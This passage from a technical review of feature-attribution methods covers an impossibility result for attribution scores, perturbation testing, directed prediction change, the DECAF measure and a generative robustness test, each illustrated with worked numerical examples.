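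Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a rule that turns the score into a yes or no. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct "yes" for any model where "yes" is right, and its specificity is the same for "no". For any such rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This worst-case result shows that any rule will fail on some models, but the rule could still work on a network trained on real data.

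The researchers therefore also ran experiments on five tables and three image collections, with ten networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in nearly every case. Gradients and LIME, which focus on the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on the tables. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. Shapley values compare a case with the whole range of replacement values, so their failure on questions about small changes is a reason to use them for other questions and doesn't prove that their arithmetic is wrong.

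The theorem doesn't rule out testing a feature directly by changing it and running the model. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a pixel of a watermark affects a diagnosis. It counts a change in output of more than 0.01 as an effect, and the pixel may vary by up to 0.05. If the output never changes by more than the input does, the formula of Bilodeau and colleagues gives each random trial at least a 40% chance of revealing an effect that exists. Five trials then find it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%, with no false positives.

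The researchers estimate that ten pixels that can vary together require roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, which matches a chance of about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000, per run. At the same rate, 20 pixels would require about 200 million runs. This many runs are needed to cover every possible pattern of changes, but a hospital that only wants to know what happens when the watermark is covered needs one run.

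### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Recent measures are meant to be more specific about what a score should predict. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The Directed Prediction Change* that the gradient of a linear model did hardly better than random scores on the deletion test, although the gradient describes such a model perfectly. In the earlier example of 2x₁ + 2x₂ with the input (3, −1), the gradient gives both features positive scores. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 6, but setting x₂ to zero raises it by 2, which counts as an error in the deletion test. The positive score for x₂ is still correct, because changing x₂ from −1 to 0 is an increase, and the output increases too.

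Directed prediction change corrects this by multiplying each change in the output by two signs, that of the score and that of the change in the feature:

sign(score) × sign(change in the feature) × (change in the output)

This gives +6 for x₁ and +2 for x₂, so both count as correct. Iselborn and colleagues tested the measure on 4,744 settings of seven attribution methods, using credit records and images of skin lesions. With the correction, the gradient scored well above the other methods on linear models. The correction worked less well on images, possibly because each step changes many pixels at once and their directions can conflict.

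The new measure needed 40 model runs per explanation and was almost ten times faster than infidelity, which needed 640. Infidelity is an older measure that adds random noise to the input and checks whether the scores predict the resulting change in the model's output. The two measures mostly agreed, but they tended to rank LIME's settings in opposite orders on one network. The right test depends on whether a score describes removing a feature or changing it slightly, so the ordinary deletion test still suits methods that compare an input with a replacement value.

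Lei You's DECAF compares a model's outputs on two versions of an input, such as the same object in front of two backgrounds. It starts from the same blurred image, reveals each version step by step, and records the difference between the two outputs at each step. If the difference is negligible once both images are fully visible, every earlier difference counts as "fragility". Otherwise, differences in the same direction as the final one count as "evidence" and those in the opposite direction as "contradiction". For example, differences of +0.1, −0.2, +0.3 and finally +0.4 give an average evidence of 0.2 and an average contradiction of 0.05 over the four steps. Their sum, 0.25, is the average size of the four differences.

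A test on 72 image networks compared pairs of cases with nearly the same total response but different behaviour, such as switching to the class that usually goes with the new background. The largest of the three components matched the observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, while the total alone matched it in 35.0%, about what guessing among three options would give.

A second experiment is more relevant to deletion curves, which also add up responses to partly hidden images. Revealing the images patch by patch, instead of sharpening them as a whole, raised the total response by almost 80%. Evidence barely changed but fragility more than quadrupled, so much of the extra response came from pairs of images that the networks treated almost alike when complete. Fragility does not identify the cause, which could be that half-revealed images look unfamiliar or that a prediction is close to the boundary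 between two classes.

Robustness tests check whether similar inputs get similar scores, usually by adding a little noise to an image and comparing the scores before and after. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the noise may also change the model's output, and then the scores should change too. In one of their examples, barely visible noise made a network misclassify about half of the altered images. They therefore train a small generative network for each image to produce similar images that keep the same class and nearly the same output. They then measure the average distance between the original image's scores and those of the generated images.

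The researchers compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three datasets. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, whereas the order changed under older measures. Their condition of "nearly the same output" was loose. It allowed the raw output for the class to differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of that class by a factor of about 150 if the other outputs stay the same. A consistent order doesn't show that the most robust method is the most accurate. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was the second most robust method, but its scores were the worst at predicting what happened when the researchers removed groups of pixels.
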